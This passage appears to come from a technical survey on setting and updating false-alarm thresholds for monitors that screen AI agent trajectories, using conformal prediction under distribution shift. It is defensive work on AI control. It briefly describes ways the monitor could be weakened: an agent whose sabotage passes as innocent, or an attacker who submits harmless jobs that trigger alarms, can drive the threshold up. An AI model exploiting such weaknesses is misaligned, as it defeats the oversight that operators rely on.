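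## Updating the threshold during deployment

An operator who learns soon after each trajectory whether it was safe can adjust the threshold in response to the monitor's mistakes. This requires no estimate of the shift and no assumption about where new tasks come from. However, it provides what *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls a weaker guarantee, which covers only the average error over the whole stream of cases.

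### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that replaces the fixed target α with a working level αₜ. The threshold for trajectory t is the one that split conformal prediction would set for a target of αₜ. After each safe trajectory, the operator updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it stayed silent, and γ is the step size.

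With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, and a safe trajectory that triggers no alarm raises it by 0.05 points. In the running example, one false alarm moves the threshold from the 476th smallest calibration score to the 481st. The level returns to 5% after 19 safe trajectories in a row without an alarm.

The proof is short. Suppose that T safe trajectories produce E false alarms. Adding up all the updates gives

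α_end = α₁ + γ(αT − E),

because every intermediate level cancels. Rearranging this gives

E/T − α = (α₁ − α_end)/(γT).

The level can't drift far, because below zero the threshold is infinite. The monitor then raises no false alarms, and the level can only rise. Above 1, the monitor alarms on everything, and the level can only fall. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the average false alarm rate differs from α by at most

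(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a step size of 0.01 and a starting level of 5%, this bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 labelled safe trajectories and about one point after 10,000. Most of the 9.6 points covers cases where the false alarm rate is too low. The rate can be too high only if the level has fallen, and the level can fall by at most 0.06. The average false alarm rate over the first 1,000 safe trajectories is therefore at most 5.6%.

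This guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, even one chosen by an adversary, and however poor the monitor is. But it requires letting the threshold become infinite, which switches the monitor off. Starting from 5%, six false alarms in a row push the level below zero, and with 500 calibration scores the threshold then stays infinite for the next 18 safe trajectories. An operator who caps the threshold to keep the monitor running loses the guarantee, because every safe trajectory from a new task could score above the cap.

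### Step sizes and later variants

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold more erratic. In the table, the target and the starting level are both 5%.

| Step size | Bound after 1,000 safe trajectories, either direction | Most the average rate can exceed 5% | False alarms in a row that push the level below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.1 points | 5.1 points | 53 |
| 0.005 | 19.1 points | 1.1 points | 11 |
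| 0.01 | 9.6 points | 0.6 points | 6 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 points | 0.2 points | 2 |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of stock prices with a 90% coverage target. They also recalculated the quantile each day from the latest 1,250 trading days, so the method adapted to new data in two ways. They display results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With updating, coverage on these four stayed close to 90% in every two-year window, with deviations about as large as chance would produce. With a fixed level, the intervals failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Markets suit this method because every prediction gets a correct label a day later.

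The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which the operator doesn't know. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) therefore run several copies of the rule with different step sizes and favour those that have done well recently. This method, dynamically tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), controls errors over shorter periods as well as over the whole run, and it can switch to a larger step after a sudden change. An earlier method for combining step sizes weighted old and recent performance similarly, so it could be slow to react.

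*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shrinks the step over time, so the threshold converges to the right value if the data are independent draws from one distribution. The paper proves that with a fixed step, the threshold keeps returning to extremes where a monitor would alarm on everything or on nothing. Long-run bounds still hold for suitable rates of decay, but once the step is small, the monitor will react slowly to new tasks.

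*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adapts a type of controller that engineers use in thermostats. It updates the threshold directly instead of adjusting a level that determines it. One term reacts to the latest error, a second corrects for accumulated errors, and a third forecasts the next scores. The third term would help with false alarms that follow a schedule, such as a monthly payroll run, but a new task gives it no pattern to learn from. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several such controllers with different settings, because they respond differently after a change.

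### What a long-run average allows

Suppose a new task makes up 2% of safe traffic and sets off a false alarm every time. The rule can still meet its long-run guarantee exactly, with an overall false alarm rate of 5%, by holding the other 98% of safe traffic to about 3.1%. In 10,000 safe trajectories, the new task would produce 200 false alarms and the rest would produce 300.

The higher threshold also makes the monitor miss more unsafe trajectories on the familiar tasks. In the earlier bell-curve example, the share it catches would fall from 90% to about 85%.

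When a new task arrives in a short burst, the correction may come too late. Suppose a customer runs five safe trajectories of an unfamiliar kind and all five set off the alarm. By then the level has fallen to 0.25%, but the customer has finished. The next trajectories come from ordinary work, and at the new threshold the bell-curve monitor catches only about 55% of unsafe behaviour. The level needs 95 safe trajectories without an alarm to return to 5%. An attacker could exploit this by first submitting a few harmless jobs that set off the alarm.

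The long-run average can be right even when the threshold is almost always wrong, because the level may swing between far too high and far too low so that the errors cancel out. Bastani and colleagues first raised this criticism, and Gibbs and Candès discuss it. The experiments with DtACI showed no sign of such swings, but the long-run theorem doesn't rule them out.

Operators who can recognise a task when it starts can give it its own level. The same bound then applies to that task, with T counting only its safe trajectories. With a step size of 0.05, the task's false alarm rate over its first 100 safe trajectories is at most 7%, even if all of them score higher than anything in the calibration set. In that case, however, the rule meets the bound by switching the monitor off for most of them. Adding the task's labelled safe scores to its calibration set as they arrive is a better long-term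 solution, because the threshold can then settle at a finite value that suits the task.

### Labels for false alarms and for misses

The rule requires a label of safe or unsafe for each trajectory. Reviewers normally check only the trajectories that raise alarms, which is enough to track false alarms if most trajectories are safe. The operator can count every trajectory that raises no alarm as safe and be wrong only about the unsafe ones the monitor missed. Even if one trajectory in ten were unsafe and the monitor missed a fifth of those, a rule with a 5% target would produce an actual false alarm rate of 5.1%.

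The same shortcut fails when the goal is to control misses. A rule that targets the miss rate raises the threshold slightly after each unsafe trajectory the monitor catches and lowers it after each one it misses. If reviewers look only at alarms, they never find misses, so the threshold keeps rising until the monitor stops raising alarms. After that, no labels arrive to correct it.

Random review of silent trajectories breaks this loop but takes a lot of labour. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor misses 20% of those, so one trajectory in 5,000 is a miss. Reviewers who check a random 1% of silent trajectories will find about one miss per 500,000 total trajectories. To stay unbiased, the rule must count that miss 100 times, since 99 others probably went unseen. With a step size of 0.01, that one miss would move the level by almost its entire range. The step size must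 therefore be far smaller, which makes the rule adapt far more slowly. Planted test attacks give faster labels because the operator already knows they are unsafe, but the resulting miss rate applies only to attacks like the planted ones.

Reviewers' labeling errors shift the long-run false-alarm rate. If reviewers wrongly judge one false alarm in ten to be a real catch, a rule with a 5% target settles at about 5.5%. The opposite mistake, dismissing a real catch as a false alarm, is more dangerous because it raises the threshold each time. An agent whose sabotage looks innocent to reviewers therefore gradually makes its monitor less sensitive.

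### Labels that arrive late

Careful review can take days, during which the agent completes many more trajectories. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) studied a version of the rule in which every label arrives after the same delay. If the delay is 50 trajectories, the level for trajectory 51 depends on the outcome of trajectory 1, the level for trajectory 52 on the outcome of trajectory 2, and so on. The rule therefore splits into 50 separate sequences, each updated on every 50th trajectory. With 10,000 safe trajectories and a step size of 0.01, each sequence gets 200 labels, so the average false alarm rate can exceed its target by up to three percentage points. Without the delay, the limit would be 0.06 points.

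A single threshold that responds to each label on arrival has a better bound. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that its average error is within

B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

of the target, where B is the highest possible score, η is the step size on the score scale and d is the longest delay. For scores between 0 and 1, a step of 0.01, a delay of 50 and 10,000 trajectories, the bound is 1.5 points, of which the delay contributes half a point. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also applies each update when the label arrives, and discards labels that take longer than a fixed limit.

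Neither bound helps a task that ends before its first label arrives. El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors faded at a steady rate, but less well when the data switched between regimes. After an abrupt shift, there is no such time scale. For a monitor, it is simplest to compare the review delay with the length of a typical new task. If reviews take a week and most new tasks finish in two days, updating can help only when the same task comes back.

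Review teams can also run out of capacity. Wang and Simeone consider an operator who can follow up at most K pending cases at a time. Their method randomly chooses which cases to track and for how long, and gives more weight to the outcomes it observes to make up for the missing ones. Ignoring constants, the gap between the average error and the target shrinks like (d/T)^(K/(K + 1)), where d is the maximum delay and T is the number of cases. With d = 100 and T = 10,000, this is 10% for one tracked case, 2.2% for five and 1% for unlimited tracking, so a small review team loses little. In tests on tasks such as tumour segmentation and question answering, average errors came close to the target. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the learner likewise sees a label only when it asks for one, but the paper handles delays with interleaved copies of its algorithm, which again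 divides the labels among the copies.

### When the target is out of reach

In many applications, the aim is to limit how much of the released work is bad. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied language models that extract names from text, answer questions, classify items or fill in JSON records. The system emits an answer if its reliability score is at least λ and abstains otherwise. For a monitor, emitting an answer corresponds to letting a trajectory through, and abstaining corresponds to stopping it.

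Some targets require a minimum amount of abstention, however good the score is. Let μ be the average loss if the system emitted everything, α the highest average loss allowed among emitted answers, and M the highest possible loss on one answer. If the system emits a share p of its answers, they contribute at most αp to μ, and the rest contribute at most M(1 − p). So μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), and the share on which the system abstains must be at least

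(μ − α)/(M − α).

For example, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 24% when extracting names from news articles. To reduce the average loss to 10% on the inputs it answers, it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. By the same arithmetic, if 24% of an agent's trajectories on a new task were unsafe, a monitor would have to stop at least 15.6% of them to keep the unsafe share of released trajectories at 10%. A false alarm target doesn't require a monitor to stop any trajectories, because a monitor that never raises an alarm always meets it.

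Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, such as from news articles to social media. The 16 transfers covered three pairs of datasets and up to six models, with a target loss of 10%. The average loss on the new dataset was between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target required abstaining on at least a third of inputs in every transfer. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, as did adaptive conformal inference with each of seven step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. The few runs that met the target emitted almost nothing. Kotte concludes that adaptation can't overcome an infeasible target.

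### A reversed sign in the adaptive rule

The update printed in the paper is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − loss on answer t),

where an abstention counts as zero loss. Since the system emits answers that score at least λ, a bad answer ought to raise λ. The printed rule lowers it, and the accompanying text describes the same direction. After a run of wrong answers, the system would emit more. After a run of abstentions, λ would rise and the system would abstain even more.

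The results suggest that the experiments used this rule too. In eight of the 16 transfers, the adaptive system abstained on at most 10% of inputs, and in five others it abstained on at least 75%. One three-billion-parameter model emitted 99% of its answers on social media text, with an average loss of 53%, the same as with no threshold. With the sign corrected and a threshold that could rise high enough to block every answer, the loss from emitted answers, averaged over all inputs in that dataset, would have been at most about 18%, but the reported figure is 52%. Larger steps also led to less abstention on average, although a working rule with a 10% target should abstain sooner when it takes larger steps.

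Even with the sign corrected, the rule would not control the quantity that Kotte's target limits, which is the share of emitted answers that are bad. The rule counts abstentions as zero loss, so, like the thresholds in *BOKBO*, it controls bad emitted answers as a share of all inputs. A corrected rule would therefore probably still miss the target for emitted answers on many of these transfers, but it should meet the target per input, which the printed rule missed in 11 of 16 transfers at a step size of 0.01. Updating only after emitted answers would control the right quantity, but the system could then raise λ above every score and never emit again.

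None of this affects the minimum-abstention formula or the finding that fixed thresholds failed on most new datasets. But the adaptive rule's 14 failures are weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference as Gibbs and Candès defined it.

Kotte reports much better results under gradual shift. When the test data came from later in each dataset, violations occurred in 15 of 25 configurations with a fixed threshold but in one with updating. When Kotte oversampled difficult examples by up to three times, violations rose from 8% to 56% with the fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with updating. These results are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how often the system abstained. If these runs used the reversed rule, the system could have avoided violations by gradually coming to abstain on almost every example.

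The paper also tests a monitor that receives the correct label for every input, including those on which it abstained. It emits an output only when a running confidence bound on the loss above its threshold is within the target. On the 16 transfers it had no violations, because it certified none of them and abstained on essentially every input. Where the target was feasible, it emitted 65% of one model's JSON records at the 10% target without an error, and 97% of the answers on news text at a 40% target, with an average loss of 26%.

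Kotte argues that this monitor succeeds because it sees labels on abstained inputs, and supports this with an impossibility proof for systems that see labels only on emitted answers. In the proof, an adversary makes the first emitted answer wrong, so the average loss at that moment is 100%. The same adversary would defeat the monitor with full labels, because it also has to decide before it sees the answer's label. The proof therefore shows that no useful system, with or without the extra labels, can keep its realised loss within the target at every moment under arbitrary shift. For an agent monitor, full labels would in any case mean reviewing every trajectory.

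### From short conversations to long ones

Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, tested updating on a realistic change in chatbot use. The system forecasts how many tokens each reply will use and sets an upper limit that should cover 90% of replies. Besanson calibrated the limit on 12,714 replies from short ChatGPT conversations and applied it to 29,314 replies from long ones. The fixed limit was far too high, covering 98.8% of replies. Updating the limit with adaptive conformal inference, using a step size of 0.02, brought coverage to 90.0%.

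Longer trajectories give a monitor more chances of a false alarm, as the earlier calculations showed, but here the move to longer conversations made the fixed limit too loose. A monitor with the same problem would have a false alarm rate of 1.2% instead of the intended 10%, and would miss unsafe trajectories that it could have caught at the intended rate. Operators who check only for excess alarms would not notice this problem.

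Over 29,314 replies, the theorem guarantees an average within 0.16 percentage points of 90%, so a close match with the target was expected. The labels were also ideal, because a reply's true length is known as soon as it ends. The study therefore shows that the update works as intended with instant, accurate feedback on reply length, but it doesn't test the update with safety labels.

### Weighting similar prompts while updating

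*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines reweighting with updating. It gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, falls back on the most recent prompts when none are similar, and adjusts the level after each error. It needs a label after every response, unlike DS-CP and CoFact, the two methods for shifting prompts described earlier.

Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run bound of Gibbs and Candès holds for any weights, including useless ones, so a good long-run error rate is no evidence that the weights help. To test whether the weights help, they compared each method's error rate just after a shift with that of plain adaptive conformal inference, using thresholds that were equally strict on average. They used simulated streams and real outputs from small language models, which answered questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA or continued prompts that can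 lead to toxic text.

Every online method reached its long-run target. After a shift, the weighted method's error rate was within 0.55 percentage points of the plain rule's in every setting, and DtACI did as well or better in most of them. The weights gave no consistent gain even in further tests that the researchers designed in advance to favour them. The weighted method's one advantage was convenience, since it performed about as well as the plain rule with a middling number of recent cases to calibrate on, but didn't require anyone to choose that number.

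For a single prompt at a fixed level, the researchers rely on an earlier bound by Barber and colleagues for weighted calibration data. That bound gives no guarantee when every past prompt has a completely different score distribution. When a new task has no similar past prompts, the method uses recent cases instead, so it behaves much like the plain rule with a short calibration window.

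## Detecting new tasks and auditing the threshold on them

An operator can treat a new task differently only after noticing that it is new. Sometimes a customer announces the task, or the agent asks for a tool it has never used. Otherwise the operator has to infer from the requests that the task is new, usually before anyone has labelled a trajectory. Several methods can do this with a known false-alarm rate, but the operator needs labels to find out whether the threshold still works on the new task.

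### A p-value for one request

A novelty score is a number that is higher for requests unlike past ones, such as the distance from a request's embedding to the nearest embedding in a reference set. Suppose the operator draws 500 requests at random from familiar traffic, none of them in the reference set, and scores them. The conformal p-value of a new request is

p = (1 + number of familiar requests that score at least as high)/(n + 1).

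(*ConfHit* (2026) gives the version of this formula for scores where low values are unusual.) If four of the 500 score at least as high as the new request, p is 5/501, or about 1%. By the rank argument, a familiar request gets a p-value of 1% or less at most 1% of the time. An operator who reports every request with a p-value of 1% or less as novel will therefore wrongly report roughly one familiar request in 100, or 100 a day for a service that receives 10,000 familiar requests a day.

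Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, instead show how to limit the share of reports that are false. The p-values depend on each other because they share one calibration set, but a standard procedure for multiple tests still works under this kind of dependence. For a batch of 200 requests and a 10% limit, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 0.1/200, and reports the k requests with the smallest p-values. Four requests that score above all 500 familiar ones are enough for a report, since each has a p-value of 1/501, just below 4 × 0.1/200. Like the guarantee for the basic conformal threshold, this one holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version for the one set the operator has.

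A small p-value means that the request would be unusual in familiar traffic, but not that its task is unusual compared with other tasks, which is what matters for hierarchical conformal prediction. To test that, the operator would have to give each task one score and rank the new task among the calibration tasks. With 20 calibration tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a test at the 1% level could never flag a new task.

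### Betting that the traffic has changed

A new task may produce requests that are each only slightly odd, with no single p-value small enough to signal a change. A conformal test martingale combines the evidence across requests. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes it as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the data are not exchangeable.

The operator ranks each new request among all requests so far, including earlier deployment requests, and breaks ties at random. If the requests are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. P-values from one fixed calibration set are not independent, so they can't be used here. The operator then multiplies the capital by a betting function g(p) that averages 1 over [0, 1]. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) shows that, if the requests are exchangeable,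 the expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital.

One choice is g(p) = 0.5/√p, which is large when p is small. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) includes it in a family of betting functions, but the exponent is printed with the wrong sign.

| Request | p-value | Capital multiplied by | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
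| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 39 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 138 |

If the requests are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore report a change at the fifth request. The 1% limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream, however long it runs, whereas the single p-value allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm on every request.

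*WATCH* (2025) uses a gentler bet, 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with a negative ε for bets on small p-values. Because ε can't go below −2 without risking negative capital, no request can more than double the capital, and reaching a reporting threshold of 100 takes at least seven requests. The bets may depend only on past p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale built on the full data would stay constant under exchangeability, so it couldn't detect anything.

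In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the martingale didn't grow if the change came before the first observation, because the changed data were exchangeable with each other. When the change came after 100 ordinary observations, most of the 50 runs missed it, although the model's accuracy had fallen by more than ten points. Most slow drifts also went undetected. Because each new request joins the comparison set, a new task gradually stops looking unusual, and the capital can shrink again.

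Two-sample tests compare a whole batch of deployment requests with the calibration requests. In the most common kind, the operator trains a classifier to tell the two apart and tests it on new examples. If the two don't differ, the classifier can only guess. Getting at least 113 of 200 examples right would be evidence of a difference at the 5% level. That level applies to a single test planned in advance. An operator who repeats the test every month on independent batches has a 46% chance of at least one false report within a year.

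### Rejecting requests outside a service's scope

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to a language model service that should answer only some kinds of request. They train a linear classifier on the model's activations to separate supported requests from examples of unsupported ones, using the layer where it separates them best. They then set the rejection threshold with split conformal prediction on supported requests, so that the service wrongly rejects about 5% of them. The check runs before the model writes an answer and adds 1.5% to the time of one pass through the model.

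They tested it on six kinds of change and also tried other scores on the same layer. The Mahalanobis distance in the table measures how far a request is from the average supported request, adjusted for how much supported requests vary in each direction.

| Supported requests | Requests in the test | Rejected by the linear classifier | Rejected by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation sentences | 100% | 100% |
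| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic benchmark | 40% | 0% |
| Travel | Banking | 94% | 92% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 4% | 18% |
| 38 banking intents | The same intents, reworded | 13% | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% |

Both scores caught obvious changes of subject, but the linear classifier missed nearly all the unsupported banking requests. Its AUROC on banking intents was 0.45 here but 0.96 in a separate comparison in the paper, and it isn't clear why the two differ so much. The Mahalanobis distance rejected every reworded request, although the service could have handled all of them.

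SCOPE also tests whether a stream of requests has changed. It keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. With a baseline rejection rate of 5%, each rejection multiplies the score by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Three rejections at the start bring the score to 216, past the limit of 100 for reporting a change. Li and colleagues show that the chance of a false report is at most 1%, again by Ville's inequality.

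That figure holds only if the service's true rejection rate for supported requests is no higher than the baseline, and the conformal threshold ensures this only on average. If an unlucky calibration set makes the true rate 7%, the limit on false reports rises to about 3.7%. The order-statistic bound would fix this. The test would also probably miss a new task that makes up 5% of traffic, even if the service rejected every one of that task's requests, because the evidence shrinks on average unless the service rejects more than about 15% of all requests.

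### Shift tests during the COVID-19 pandemic

The reworded banking requests were novel but harmless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Chorok Lee, 2026) shows the same problem on a larger scale in supply-chain models. Lee trained classifiers on a company's orders from before February 2020 to predict eight properties of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee then used conformal prediction, calibrated on data from February to July 2020, to turn each prediction into a set of options with a coverage target of 90%. Lee measured coverage on orders after July 2020, averaging over 50 models for each property.

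| Property predicted | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Drop in points | Importance of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 91% | 14% | 77.1 | 54% |
| Shipping conditions | 94% | 22% | 71.6 | 51% |
| Sales group | 84% | 12% | 71.2 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91% | 73% | 18.5 | 49% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 95% | 84% | 11.3 | 29% |
| Plant | 92% | 81% | 10.6 | 24% |
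| Delivery terms (order) | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 24% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 43% |

Three standard shift tests reported a change for all eight, but their results had almost no relation to the drop in coverage, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. One test, a classifier, told the two periods apart with over 99.9% accuracy. It could do this whether or not the change affected the predictions, because some inputs, such as order numbers, hardly overlapped between the periods. Another test, the population stability index, counted as positive above 0.002, while the usual cutoff for a significant shift is 0.1. With tens of thousands of orders, even a trivial change is detectable.

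The models' confidence in their predictions rose on the three properties where coverage collapsed, so monitoring it would have been misleading.

Lee proposes a different diagnostic, which the operator can compute before deployment. It uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, to measure the top input's share of total importance. A model that relies on one input is fragile if that input changes. The rank correlation between this share and the drop in coverage was 0.83 for the eight properties, and 0.85 when Lee added eight datasets from other fields. A cutoff of 40% flagged five of the six cases where coverage fell by more than 15 points. It also flagged one harmless case, the sales office.

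The evidence for the cutoff is weak. Lee chose it using the supply-chain results, and four of the eight added datasets had no real shift. The cutoff caught one of the two added datasets with a large drop. It also seems specific to gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model in the main study. With a small neural network, the correlation was 0.43 and not statistically significant, and coverage fell by 78 points on the sales group even though the top input had only 28% of the importance. Most agent monitors are neural networks, so a low share would give their operators little assurance that coverage will hold.

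Lee also tried restoring coverage with adaptive conformal inference, which raised it by 48 to 72 points on the three worst properties but made most answer sets too large to be useful. The sets for the sales group contained between 74% and 89% of the 459 options. Only the sets for shipping conditions stayed small enough to use, at about 30% of 45 options. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points for shipping conditions and by only two for the sales group, in a single run each. For a monitor, the equivalent of a huge answer set is a threshold so high that the monitor flags almost nothing.

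### How many labels an audit needs

To check whether the old threshold works on a new task, the operator draws trajectories from that task at random, has someone label them, and counts the alarms on the safe ones. Suppose 20 are safe. If the false alarm rate on the task is 5%, the chance that four or more of them set off the alarm is only 1.6%, so four alarms are good evidence that the rate is above 5%.

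Few alarms are much weaker evidence that the false alarm rate is acceptable. If the true rate is 10%, there is still a 12% chance of seeing no alarms in 20 safe trajectories. To certify with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the operator needs 59 independent safe trajectories without an alarm, the same minimum as for the order-statistic bound. An audit that allows one alarm needs 93 trajectories, and one that allows two needs 124. The operator has to choose the audit's size beforehand, because extending a failed audit from 59 trajectories to 93 gives the threshold a second chance to pass.

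| True false alarm rate on the new task | Chance of four or more alarms in 20 | Chance of no alarms in 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.1% | 55% |
| 2% | Under 0.1% | 30% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 59% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 89% | Under 0.1% |

A good threshold will often fail the stricter audit. With a true rate of 2%, it passes less than a third of the time. If it fails, the highest of the 59 scores is a valid threshold for the task under the order-statistic bound. An operator who keeps the old threshold if it passes and otherwise switches to the highest score has 95% confidence either way. With fewer labels, the methods for combining them with calibration tasks are the better choice.

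Auditing many tasks also produces false verdicts. If an operator audits 20 new tasks with 20 safe trajectories each, and the true false-alarm rate is 5% on every task, there is a 27% chance that at least one task has four or more alarms.

None of this measures how often the monitor misses unsafe trajectories. To measure that, the operator needs unsafe trajectories from the new task. Certifying a miss rate of at most 20% with 95% confidence requires at least 14 of them, and the monitor must catch them all. On a new task, most will have to be planted attacks.

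### Checking the audit after every label

Reviewers deliver labels one at a time, and an operator will want to check the number of false alarms as it grows. Repeating an ordinary test after each label raises the chance of rejecting a sound threshold. Suppose that after each safe trajectory, the operator recalculates the probability of getting at least that many false alarms if the true rate is 5%, and rejects the threshold as soon as this probability is 5% or lower. The operator would then reject a threshold with a true rate of 5% about 12% of the time within 28 safe trajectories, and the chance keeps growing after that.

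Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a lower confidence bound on the error rate that holds at all times simultaneously. The operator raises a warning when this bound exceeds the sum of the calibration error rate, a margin for estimation error in that rate, and a tolerance chosen in advance. If the true average error rate never exceeds the calibration rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a warning is at most δ. The data must be independent but can come from different distributions. The operator can also compare the bound with an absolute limit, such as 5%.

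The method does not warn about harmless shifts. One test applied it to a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently trigger a warning, but moving them sideways did, even though people would find that change the least troublesome. In another test, fog on photographs consistently triggered warnings only at its most severe level.

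The betting rule from SCOPE can be adapted to false alarms. Starting from 1, the operator multiplies the evidence by 4 for each false alarm and by 0.80/0.95 for each safe trajectory without one, and rejects the threshold if the evidence reaches 20. The chance of ever rejecting a threshold with a true rate of 5% or less is then at most 5%. Four false alarms within 18 trajectories are enough to reject it, but four in 20 bring the evidence only to 16. A similar bet in the other direction certifies the 5% limit after 73 trajectories without a false alarm, or 113 with one. The fixed audits needed 59 and 93, so an audit that lets the operator check the results at any time takes about a fifth more labels.

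Each new task needs its own tracker. If a task makes up 2% of safe traffic and always sets off the alarm, it raises the overall false alarm rate only from 5% to 6.9%. A tracker for the whole service might need thousands of labels to detect that increase.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a model with fewer human labels. A second model labels a large sample, and the operator uses a few human labels to estimate and subtract the average error in its labels. The guarantee holds regardless of the second model's accuracy, but an inaccurate model gives no benefit. In a test with a question-answering model, each step provided one human label and 15 automatic ones. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The combined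 method raised a warning at about step 500, while human labels alone raised one at step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the warning came at step 450.

Even the fastest of these came 170 steps after the limit was passed, and the researchers generally allowed a generous 25% chance of a false warning. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the delay is shorter when the error rate rises more. An operator can therefore expect to quickly catch a new task that raises the error rate sharply, but a task with a false alarm rate of 8% may finish before the tracker has enough labels to detect the problem.

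### Training a model to predict the failures

With a few hundred labels, the operator can also learn where the old classifier fails on the new data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) divides the new labelled data in two. It trains an audit model on one part to predict whether the old classifier will be right, and calibrates on the other, either after correcting the old classifier's probabilities or with separate guarantees for the cases that the audit model marks as reliable and unreliable.

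Coverage over the new data as a whole meets its target no matter how poor the audit model is. Coverage for truly unreliable cases can fall short of the target by up to (1 + α) times the fraction of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group, divided by the fraction that are truly unreliable. For example, if the target is 90% (α = 0.1), 20% of cases are unreliable, and the audit model misplaces 5% of all cases, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable group is only 62.5%.

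In one experiment, the old classifier was trained to find tumours in images from one hospital, and a tenth of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labels, every method reached 90% coverage overall. On images where the old classifier was unreliable, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of that level, and the audited versions came closer with answer sets of similar size. Retraining the classifier gave needlessly large sets. The guarantee covers the mixture of images from both hospitals, but not the second hospital alone.

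For a monitor, the audit model would predict which safe trajectories will set off false alarms. This is impractical for a small audit because the labels have to be split. If the operator has 59 safe trajectories and trains the model on 30, the remaining 29 are too few to form two groups of at least 19, the minimum size. Zhou and colleagues also name very small samples as the method's main weakness.

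### What to do before there are labels

Until the labels arrive, the operator can decline the new task, send all of it to human reviewers, lower the threshold so that the monitor raises alarms more readily, or leave the threshold unchanged and claim no guarantee for that task.

Suppose a new task produces 1,000 trajectories, ten of them unsafe, and reviewers read every alarm and make no mistakes. The table uses the earlier bell-curve monitor, which catches 90% of unsafe trajectories at the old threshold. The provisional threshold is set to give 10% false alarms on familiar work. The new task's scores may resemble those from familiar work or those from the noisy task with 30% false alarms.

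| Fallback | Safe trajectories refused | Reviews if the task is like familiar work | Reviews if it is noisy | Unsafe trajectories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 990 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lower the threshold | 0 | 109 | 441 | 0.5 on average |
| Keep the old threshold | 0 | 59 | 306 | 1 on average |

The last column is optimistic for both thresholds because it assumes that unsafe work on the new task scores well above safe work. If what counts as unsafe is different on the new task, the monitor may miss most unsafe work at either threshold, and the operator would see nothing wrong.

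Declining new tasks is the safest choice but inconveniences customers the most. It also produces no trajectories, so the operator never learns whether the threshold would have worked. Human review takes the most labour, but each review also produces a label. After reviewing about 60 safe trajectories, the operator can certify the old threshold or set a new one, and stop reviewing everything. A new threshold may still miss many unsafe trajectories. On the noisy task, one set at the highest of 59 safe scores would typically catch only about a third of them, and setting a lower threshold with the same confidence takes more labels.

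For most new tasks, it makes sense to review everything at first and to decline only work whose mistakes can't be undone. Lowering the threshold suits operators who have too few reviewers to check everything but can handle several times the usual number of alarms. Running on the old threshold without a guarantee is reasonable only where a miss would do little damage.

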